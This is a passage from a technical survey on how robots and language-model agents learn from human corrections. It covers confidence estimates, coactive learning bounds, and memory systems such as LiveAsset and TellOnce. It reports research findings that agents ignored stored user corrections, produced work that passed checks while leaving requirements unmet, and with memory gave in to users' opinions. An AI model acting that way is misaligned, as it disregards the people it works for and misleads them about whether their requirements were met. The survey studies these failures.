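Nine people corrected two real arms in five episodes each, and the robot had to identify the right objective out of three.

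| Evidence the robot used | Correct objective identified |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of pushes | 82.22% |
| Only the final path | 53.33% |
| Each push separately | 31.11% |

Treating the pushes separately was no better than guessing among the three candidates, which would be right a third of the time. The final path was also poor evidence, because people could move only one arm at a time and so even that path had stretches where the bag was out of shape. In a simpler web-based task with 15 participants and one simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence. Its accuracy dropped sharply when there were two robots.

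### Blaming the wrong feature

All of these methods assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm away because it is too close to them. The robot has no feature for distance to people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot concludes that the person wants the arm closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty does not solve this problem, because every objective the robot compares is wrong.

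Their solution is to check how efficient the push was. If the person had wanted the arm lower, they could have pushed it straight down. Let $u$ be the actual push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. In the fuller version of the work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate the robot's confidence as

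$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Imagine an arm that moves in two dimensions, with $\lambda = 1$ and closeness to the table as its only feature. A person pushes with a force of 10 units sideways and 3 downwards. A downward push of 3 units would have lowered the arm just as much, so the difference in the denominator is 109 - 9 = 100 and $\hat\beta$ is 0.01. If the person pushes 10 units down and only 1 sideways, the difference is 1 and $\hat\beta$ is also 1, a hundred times higher.

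The robot converts this estimate into a probability $p$ that its known features explain the push, and scales the update accordingly:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \eta\,p\,\big(\Phi(\tau_h) - \Phi(\tau_r)\big)$$

When $p$ is close to 1, this is the all-features rule, and when $p$ is close to 0, the robot learns almost nothing. To find typical values of $\hat\beta$, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm with a particular feature in mind, then calculated the confidence for robots with and without that feature. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. When the robot lacked it, the pushes still noticeably changed its other features, so a robot without this check would have learned something false.

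Bobu and colleagues then had another 12 people teach the robot during a task. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, using the confidence estimate brought the features of its path significantly closer to those of the desired path. When the robot had the feature, the estimate made no significant difference. With the estimate, participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, unsurprisingly, since ignoring a push doesn't help the robot work out what the person meant by it.

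One of several limits the researchers describe is that features can be correlated. In a related experiment, people demonstrated how to carry coffee while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance to a laptop but none for distance to a person. Some demonstrations also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that avoiding the laptop was the goal. Demonstrations that took a different route lowered its confidence, so the robot may need varied evidence before it can detect that a feature is missing.

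A related limit gets worse as robots use more features to represent a person's objective. With enough features, some combination will explain almost any push, and the robot may mistake the effect of a missing feature for slight clumsiness by the person.

The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. In another experiment, people showed the robot how to keep a cup close to the table. The mathematically best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like poor evidence for the right objective, even though the robot had the relevant feature, but all 12 together were enough to identify that objective.

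### Why slight improvements can be enough

One-at-a-time updates and confidence estimates are both meant to protect the robot from misleading corrections, but the theory of coactive learning suggests that this protection may be unnecessary in the long run. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) study systems such as search engines, where users rarely provide the best answer but often choose one slightly better than the one the system offered.

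In each round $t$, the system proposes a solution $\tau_t$ and the user responds with $\bar\tau_t$. If $\tau_t^*$ is the best possible solution, the main assumption is

$$R(\bar\tau_t) - R(\tau_t) \ge \alpha\,\big(R(\tau_t^*) - R(\tau_t)\big) - \epsilon_t$$

The user closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposal and the best solution, and $\epsilon_t$ covers the rounds in which they fall short. The learning rule is the all-features update with $\eta = 1$. After $T$ rounds, the average gap satisfies

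$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(\tau_t^*) - R(\tau_t)\big) \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t + \frac{2B\lVert\theta\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible length of the feature vector $\Phi$. If the user always closes at least the fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, the first term is zero and the average gap shrinks towards zero, however small $\alpha$ is. The system doesn't need to know $\alpha$.

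The proof is short:

1. The system proposes the solution that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's version can't score higher under those weights. As a result, each update adds at most $4B^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector $\hat\theta$. After $T$ rounds, its length is at most $2B\sqrt{T}$.
2. Each update raises $\hat\theta \cdot \theta$ by exactly the amount of the user's true improvement.
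3. $\hat\theta \cdot \theta$ can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the improvements add up to at most $2B\sqrt{T}\,\lVert\theta\rVert$. If each one closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, the gaps add up to at most $1/\alpha$ times that.

If users keep making real improvements at the same rate, their corrections must pull the weights towards the true ones. This holds even if each correction changes several features at once and falls far short of the ideal.

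People's slight improvements also seem fairly reliable. Shivaswamy and Joachims used recordings of 16 students answering questions with Google, and moved each student's clicked results to the top of the list. The new order was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%, according to human assessors' ratings. The clicks remained useful when the researchers deliberately made the original order worse.

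*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to robot arms. Users improved a planned path by moving one of its points or by choosing a better path from a ranked list. The guarantee still holds if these changes improve the path only on average. In household and grocery-checkout tasks, users could train the robots in minutes with a few corrections. But they first watched the proposed path in a simulator, so they were correcting a finished plan, as they would a single output. A person who pushes a moving arm knows much less about whether the change improves the whole path.

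### Testing the conditions on the mug

Whether the guarantee applies to the mug depends on what the person wants. The push raised closeness to the table by 0.3 and closeness to the person by 0.1. Suppose the best path is worth 0.5 more than the planned one and the weight on closeness to the table is 0.5.

| Weight on closeness to the person | True improvement from the push | Share of the gap closed |
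|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 30% |
| -1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| -2 | -0.05 | None |

In the first two cases, the push is good enough despite the accident. The all-features rule learns something false about the person's preference, but if the robot later comes too close, the person will push it away and correct the weight. In the third case, the push made the path worse by the person's own standards. An occasional push like this does little harm, because its $\epsilon_t$ is averaged over many rounds. But if the person pulls the arm towards themselves every time, the average error doesn't shrink. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same figures in every round, $\epsilon_t$ is 0.1 and the first term of the bound stays at 1, which is larger than the original gap of 0.5, so the guarantee is useless.

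The guarantee is also weak for short tasks. With a weight of 0 on closeness to the person, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $B$ is at most 1.41, so the bound is about $4.7/\sqrt{T}$. It takes about 90 corrections for this to fall below the original gap of 0.5. In practice learning can be much faster, and the simulated person in Losey and colleagues' experiment needed only about four or five corrections. But the difference between 5.24 and 3.56 corrections is exactly what matters to someone who is trying to drink their coffee, and the theorem doesn't count their effort. The one-at-a-time rule may therefore be better for a single task even though the proof does not cover it. (When the robot updates only one feature, the proof's first two steps can fail.)

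The first push on the grocery bag may also fail the test, because it squeezes the bag. The whole sequence passes if the bag ends up in a better place with its shape intact. But in Li and colleagues' study, knowing that the final path was better than the first was not enough to identify the objective reliably. The theorem guarantees good proposals over many tasks, which a system can achieve without working out the person's objective from one episode.

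The theorem also compares each proposal with the best one still available. If the robot spills the coffee in one round, the best path in the next round starts from a wet table, and the bound no longer includes the spill. This does no harm in web search, where one query rarely limits the next, but when an agent makes an early mistake, the bound leaves out much of the damage.

Finally, the guarantee requires the system and the user to share the same features. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested a case where they don't, by simulating users who ranked web pages by real relevance ratings that no linear combination of the system's features could match. The average gap levelled off above zero, as the bound allows. To address this, *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) lets users criticise an example as well as improve it, so that the system can add missing features.

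### Corrections with learned features

Designers chose all the features in the experiments above by hand. Researchers have recently begun to test what happens when a neural network learns part of the objective.

Wang and Fitzgerald used neural networks to learn value functions from corrections to a real robot arm, and also tried linear functions. With the point-by-point comparison described earlier, the average error in inferring the person's goal was 1.574 for the linear function and 0.073 for the neural network. The neural network also did better with every other way of forming the pairs. A weighted sum of features may therefore be too simple, even when a correction is taken to mean only that the new movement is better than the one it replaced. But the inputs were still hand-designed features of the movement, such as how directly it headed for the goal, so the network learned only how to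 combine them.

A method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning learns a new feature. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to the side. A network then learns a quantity that falls along this path. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested whether such paths show which object matters. They placed a cup next to the laptop and moved the arm away from both, although only the laptop was a problem. All four networks they tested learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had been, and none learned that the feature belonged to the laptop.

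Their alternative is to let the person correct the scene. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves the laptop out of its way. Because the arm's path stays the same, only the laptop can explain the change. Of the four networks trained on these edits, only the one given hand-designed descriptions of how the gripper related to each object learned a feature close to the correct one. Two networks that had to learn these relations from the scene's geometry avoided too large an area, and the original method failed. Editing the scene can also express preferences that no movement of the robot can, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. But the researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would edit a scene so informatively.

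Another option is to ask the person for a different kind of evidence. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) presents a method for learning features whose importance depends on context. Its comparisons with an earlier method used simulated answers to preference questions, not physical corrections. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language corrections to specify missing features and demonstrations to set their weights. Saying "keep away from the laptop" removes an ambiguity that the network could not resolve from the arm's movement alone.

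## How far a correction to a language-model agent should carry over

People usually correct a language-model agent with a message, and a short message can leave open how far the correction should carry over. Suppose that after step 6 of the ten-step coding example, the person had typed "not that file" instead of taking over. The agent could interpret this in at least four ways:

| Scope | What the agent does | When this is right |
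|---|---|---|
| This step | Undoes the last edit, but may return to the file later | The file needs a change, but something else has to come first |
| This task | Undoes all its edits to the file and looks for the fault elsewhere | The fault is in another file |
| This project | Never edits the file by hand | Another program generates the file and would overwrite the edits |
| Always | Avoids editing generated files in any project | The person wants the agent to learn a general lesson |

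For the widest scope, the agent also has to guess what kind of file the person had in mind.

If the agent reads the message too narrowly, it repeats the mistake and the person has to correct it again. Reading the message too broadly leads the agent to follow a rule the person never intended. For example, if the same file contained a real fault a month later, the agent would work around it with awkward changes elsewhere. This kind of error is harder to trace because the person may have forgotten the message by then.

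Let $p$ be the probability that the correction holds for the whole project, $c_n$ the cost of repeating it if the agent doesn't store it, and $c_b$ the cost of a wrong rule. Storing the rule is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{c_b}{c_n + c_b}$$

If repeated corrections would take 10 minutes and a wrong rule would waste 30, the agent should be more than 75% sure that a correction applies more widely before making it a rule. When the agent is less sure, asking a quick question often takes less time than either mistake.

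Several studies have found agents and models applying what they know about a user too broadly. *RLVF* (2024) defines overgeneralization as applying feedback to prompts where it isn't relevant, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes agents that remember the right thing but use it too often or in the wrong context. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that even true memories from ordinary conversations influenced unrelated tasks and the settings agents chose when they used tools. Agents with memory wrongly gave in to the user's opinion in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of tests, compared with 19.3% for agents without memory.

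### Working out what the person wanted

Before an agent can decide where a correction applies, it has to know what the person wanted instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAsset*, examined how often people leave this out. They sampled 1,000 follow-up messages from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions in which users objected after a turn much more often than they interrupted one. Of these messages, 331 corrected or clarified something:

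- 195 messages (58.9%) contained a requirement or the context needed to understand one. Most of these, 131 messages or 39.6% of the total, expressed preferences about how the agent should work or present its results.
- 178 messages (53.8%) pointed out a problem. Of these, 43 also stated a requirement, but the other 135 (40.8% of the total) did not.

"Not that file" is a message of the last type. The preferences seem most likely to matter in later tasks, but the categories don't record how long each one should hold, so the 39.6% is not an estimate of the share of corrections an agent should remember permanently.

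LiveAsset, Liu and colleagues' system, fills in missing requirements by comparing the agent's work before and after a correction. In their example, an agent writes a review of a hair styler. The user asks how the styler helps on busy mornings, and the agent adds that it combines drying and styling. LiveAsset infers that such reviews should connect features to the user's routine. When the user later rejects an unsupported claim about how much time the styler saves, LiveAsset keeps the first requirement and adds a second, that the agent should leave a placeholder when nobody has measured the time.

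The revised version is only the agent's guess at what the user meant, so comparing it with the original can be misleading. If the user says "not that file" and the agent edits another wrong file, the comparison suggests the wrong requirement until the user objects again.

For each expectation, LiveAsset stores an explanation of the context and the reason, a list of requirements that it can check, and any relevant facts. It then uses them as follows:

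1. When a new request arrives, LiveAsset selects the stored expectations from similar situations and gives them to the agent.
2. The agent does the work and drafts its reply.
3. Before the user sees the reply, a checker uses the explanations to decide which expectations apply and whether the agent has met them.
4. If the agent has missed something, it revises the work while keeping what was already right. This continues until the checker finds nothing missing or a revision brings no improvement.

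LiveAsset can therefore keep the reason for a correction and judge later whether that reason applies, without settling the scope when the correction arrives. Removing only the explanations lowered the share of requirements that agents met by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues found that critiques taught more than corrected actions, which also suggests that the reason for a correction is worth keeping.

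Language models simulated the users who gave the corrections in these experiments. Some tests repeated the original request from the beginning, and others used related but different tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and, for π-Bench, which covers research and office work, measure how many of the requirements from earlier corrections the agent met. For the other two benchmarks, they measure performance on the new task.

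| Test | Agent | No history | Whole history in the prompt | LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same request (π-Bench) | GPT-6 Luna | 0.218 | 0.801 | 0.925 |
| Same request (π-Bench) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.321 | 0.827 | 0.921 |
| Changed tasks (PAST-Bench) | GPT-6 Luna | 0.641 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| Changed tasks (PAST-Bench) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.601 | 0.957 | 0.866 |
| Changed tasks (SkillEvolBench) | GPT-6 Luna | 0.815 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
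| Changed tasks (SkillEvolBench) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.824 | 0.870 | 0.884 |

LiveAsset's clearest advantage was on repeated requests, which are a weak test of scope because every earlier correction still applies. On changed tasks, where an agent can apply a correction too broadly, giving the agent the entire history worked about as well as LiveAsset in three of the four comparisons and clearly better in the fourth. But this is only practical while the history is short, and a year of a user's corrections would not fit in the model's context window.

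### Remembering is not obeying

An agent can also be given the right correction and still not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues measured this in *TellOnce* (2026), using the records of one person who had used coding agents daily for about two months. They found 142 cases where an agent acted against one of the person's corrections. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. They then ran six models on the tasks with different forms of help, and removed the preference itself from the request.

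| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with criteria and a checker | 70.1% |

The agents did no better when given only the relevant rules than when given all of them, so finding the right rule was not their main difficulty. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan but didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Checking the result raised compliance by about 16 percentage points, but the agents still failed three times in ten. The exact percentages depend on one person's preferences.

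TellOnce, the researchers' system, turns a correction into a rule with a check:

1. A language model looks for a possible correction in the user's message, and reads the recent conversation to work out what it refers to.
2. The model decides whether the requirement should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no rule, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the project. If the scope remains unclear, TellOnce stores nothing.
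3. The model compares the requirement with the existing rules, and then reuses, revises or replaces one of them or adds a new one. Each change needs support in the user's own words.
4. TellOnce writes a check that specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to inspect and what counts as a violation. A separate model call reviews the check, and TellOnce tests it on made-up examples. If no check passes, a clear rule can still serve as written guidance.
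5. In later tasks, TellOnce selects the relevant rules and runs their checks before an action, after the agent has produced a file, or before it delivers its reply. The agent then has a limited number of chances to fix any violation. The user's current instructions always take precedence.

Under this procedure, "not that file" would probably not create a lasting rule. TellOnce favors applying a correction too narrowly over applying it too broadly, which makes sense if wrong rules do a lot of harm.

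In a separate test with 192 instructions, the system created no rules from the 48 that applied to only one task or the 24 whose scope was unclear. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should last. Claude Haiku 4.5, used in the same role, correctly avoided creating rules from only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions using a fixed set of patterns, so real messages may be harder to sort.

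In the main experiments, three simulated users with hidden preferences corrected each agent during a set of learning tasks, and the agent then did new tasks without corrections. ClawArena has long tasks in a shared workspace, and MemoryArena's tasks involve planning group travel. The figures are the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the best of the rival methods.

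| Test | Agent | No memory | PGMem | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

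In ClawArena, the checks lowered violations by a further 15 to 16 points. In travel planning, the checks made little difference because agents already followed most of the rules they had as text. How often agents fail to follow rules they have therefore depends on the task. Much of TellOnce's lead over PGMem came from its better rules.

Violation rates mainly show where agents applied a correction too narrowly. Following a rule where it didn't belong would count as a violation only if it broke another preference. Such mistakes might show up in task scores, which stayed about the same as with other methods.

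Zhou and colleagues compared their user simulation with real corrections from five AI researchers. It predicted well when a researcher would object (F1 of 0.906), but identified the preference behind the objection in only about two thirds of cases. Real users may therefore want things that the simulated ones never ask for.

TellOnce also learned from a simulated user's feedback about mistakes in ordinary coding tasks. Its first attempts at new tasks scored 38.2 instead of 36.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 38.6 instead of 37.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are much smaller than those for preferences, perhaps because a mistake in one program is less likely than a preference to recur in another.

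Work can also pass a check while breaking the rule. When Liu and colleagues ran both systems twice on 20 π-Bench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, 19 of TellOnce's 40 runs passed its own checks but left a requirement unmet, compared with 4 of 40 for LiveAsset. Liu and colleagues designed LiveAsset, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to it.

### Recovering a rule that nobody stated

When the scope of a correction is unclear, an agent can keep several possible rules and use later evidence to choose between them. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) demonstrates this with a robot that wipes tables. The robot should wipe up almonds gently and marker pen firmly, but it hasn't learned these rules or what "gently" means. When the teacher says only "no, gently", the robot has to work out what about the situation required wiping gently.

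The method relies on *coherence*, the requirement that a remark make sense as a response to what came before it. "No, gently" would make no sense if the robot had just wiped gently, or if the situation didn't call for gentleness. So the robot can conclude that its last action wasn't gentle and that some rule requires gentleness here. It interprets each remark in relation to the action being corrected, then combines what it has learned from successive remarks.

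In the experiments, coloured shapes took the place of almonds and marker pen. Suppose the agent acts on a red square and the teacher says "no, do it quickly". The rule could concern red things, squares, or only red squares. The agent keeps two counts for each possible rule, $\alpha$ for evidence in favour and $\beta$ for evidence against, and estimates the probability that the rule holds as

$$P(\text{rule}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

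If both counts start at 1, the correction raises all three rules from 50% to 67%. If the agent next acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", the rule for red things falls back to 50%. If it then acts slowly on a blue square and the teacher again says "no, do it quickly", the rule for squares rises to 75%. The full method also allows for the agent's uncertainty about colours.

A coding agent could treat "not that file" in the same way. If the person later approves an edit to the same file, they are less likely to have meant a permanent ban. If they object to edits in two other generated files, they are more likely to have meant a rule about generated files.

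Appelgren and Lascarides ran five trials of 100 situations each. When the teacher left half of the rules partly unstated, the full method averaged 11 mistakes, compared with 16 for an agent that learned only from "yes" and "no". The average rose to 13 when the agent ignored "yes", and to 22 when it ignored what corrections revealed about how not to act. These averages are rough because there were only five trials and the results varied widely between them.

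The simulated teacher made learning much easier than it would be with real users. It responded to every action, so a "yes" was always real approval. It also never made a mistake. In earlier work, Appelgren and Lascarides (2021) found that an agent could learn its task despite some mistaken corrections. But users of coding agents often say nothing, and treating their silence as "yes" could lead the agent to drop a rule that still holds.

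### When the person changes their mind

A person who tells an agent "Not that file" may be correcting a mistake, or may have asked for a change to that file and then thought of a better place for it. The agent should learn to act differently in the same state only if it made a mistake, because after a change of mind its earlier actions were still right given what it knew. A learner has to compare the message with the original request to tell which happened.

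In either case, the agent has to adapt partway through the task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They recorded how the agent handled an initial request, then replayed the first 60% of its actions and inserted a message. An *addition* supplied a missing detail, a *revision* corrected a wrong one, and a *retraction* removed an unnecessary one. The agent then continued from the website's current state.

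The table compares agents that received the message with agents that didn't. It shows the percentage of tasks that met the final request, for three of the six models.

| Agent | Addition, without → with | Revision, without → with | Retraction, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

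Agents that succeeded usually did so within about ten actions of the message. The benefit was smallest for retractions, partly because agents often satisfied the final request without being told that a detail no longer mattered. Even the best model failed nearly half of the tasks. But Zou and colleagues did not compare these runs with ones where the agent had the complete request from the start, so it is unclear how many failures were due to the interruption and how many to the difficulty of the task.

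One failure shows why changing course is harder for an agent than for a writing assistant. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The old starting point stayed in the map's search form, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. To give the right times, it needed to update the form and recalculate both routes as well as take note of the message.

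Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these users' messages so that the initial request and the update together matched a fixed original task. Each "revision" therefore corrected the user's own slip and did not reflect a real change of mind. The study tests whether agents can follow an update, but not whether they can tell their own error from a change in what the user wants, or whether they know how long that change should apply.

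An update should also leave the rest of the request alone. *CohortFlow* (2026) describes an agent that selects groups of patients for medical research and stores the user's request as a list of separate requirements. When the user corrects it partway through, a language model works out which requirements to add, remove or change, and ordinary software merges these changes into the list. The other requirements stay unchanged, and the agent can keep any finished work that is still valid.

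For lasting preferences, the agent has to distinguish an exception from a real change. TellOnce treats "be detailed this time" as an exception and keeps a stored preference for short answers, but it revises that preference when told "from now on, be more detailed." In a small test with 16 real corrections, TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, but it also identified the right existing rule in only 13. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested it with users whose preferences change repeatedly.

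When a preference changes, it may be better to keep the old one and mark it as withdrawn, as *HabitusMem* (2026) does, than to delete it. In one of the paper's case studies, the agent had to avoid three suggestions that relied on a withdrawn preference but worded it differently. The agent could not have recognised them if it had deleted the preference, and it might have followed them if it had kept the preference without marking it.

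### Storing a rule or changing the weights

Like CIPHER, all of these systems store corrections as text outside the model. The alternative is to train the correction into the model's weights. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Memento No More*, using corrections they wrote themselves as hints. Their agent, based on Llama 3.1 70B, looked up information in databases and did office tasks.

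In the first round, the agent learned general instructions, such as how to use each tool. Later rounds corrected its remaining mistakes:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks without any hints.
2. The researchers look for common mistakes, such as listing the same institution twice, and write a short hint for each.
3. A language model finds the steps at which the agent made each mistake.
4. At those steps, the agent chooses again with the hint in its prompt.
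5. The agent trains to behave the same way without the hint.

If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before training, $h$ the hint and $s$ the state, the training minimises

$$D\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s, h),\; \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This resembles DAgger, because the corrections apply to states that the agent reached itself. But the researchers write one hint for each kind of mistake, and the hinted model supplies the corrected actions.

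The figures are the percentages of tasks each agent solved. The last column gives results on types of database question that were not in the training data.

| Agent | Database questions | Office tasks | New types of database question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hints in the prompt | 88.4 | 81.3 | 74.7 |
| Only the hints for that type of task in the prompt | 96.9 | 89.1 | – |
| Trained, round 1 | 91.8 | 82.8 | 79.7 |
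| Trained, round 3 | 97.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 |

The agent with all the hints did worse than the one with only the relevant hints, so irrelevant hints hurt performance. Selecting the relevant rules can also get harder as a collection grows. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged TellOnce's library from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules it selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. Training avoids this selection step. Compared with the untrained agent given the hints, the trained agent also processed only 7% to 10% as much text and ran three to four times faster.

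The corrective rounds needed only 36 hints for the database questions and 24 for the office tasks. But AI researchers wrote those hints after carefully studying the agent's mistakes, and most users would not write such well-aimed ones.

Training also makes the scope of a correction harder to control. A user can write a stored rule to cover only one project, and can later read, change or delete it. A trained model has no such rule to inspect, so the only way to find out where it will apply a correction is to test it. Training on the hint about duplicate institutions could also lead a model to remove duplicates from a list where they matter. Alakuijala and colleagues found no loss of ability on standard coding and mathematics tests, but those tests wouldn't reveal this kind of error.

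The experiments in *RLVF* did test for such errors, using prompts where the feedback applied and others where it did not. Its training method substantially reduced overgeneralization, and compliance fell only slightly where the feedback was relevant. Training can therefore keep a correction within its intended scope to some extent, but the developer has to decide what that scope is and supply examples from inside and outside it.

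A model's weights are better suited to corrections that hold for every user and rarely change, such as how to use a tool. Project rules and personal preferences are safer stored as text, with checks where possible, because people may want to withdraw them. If many users make the same correction in many projects, that is good evidence that it is general enough to train into the model.
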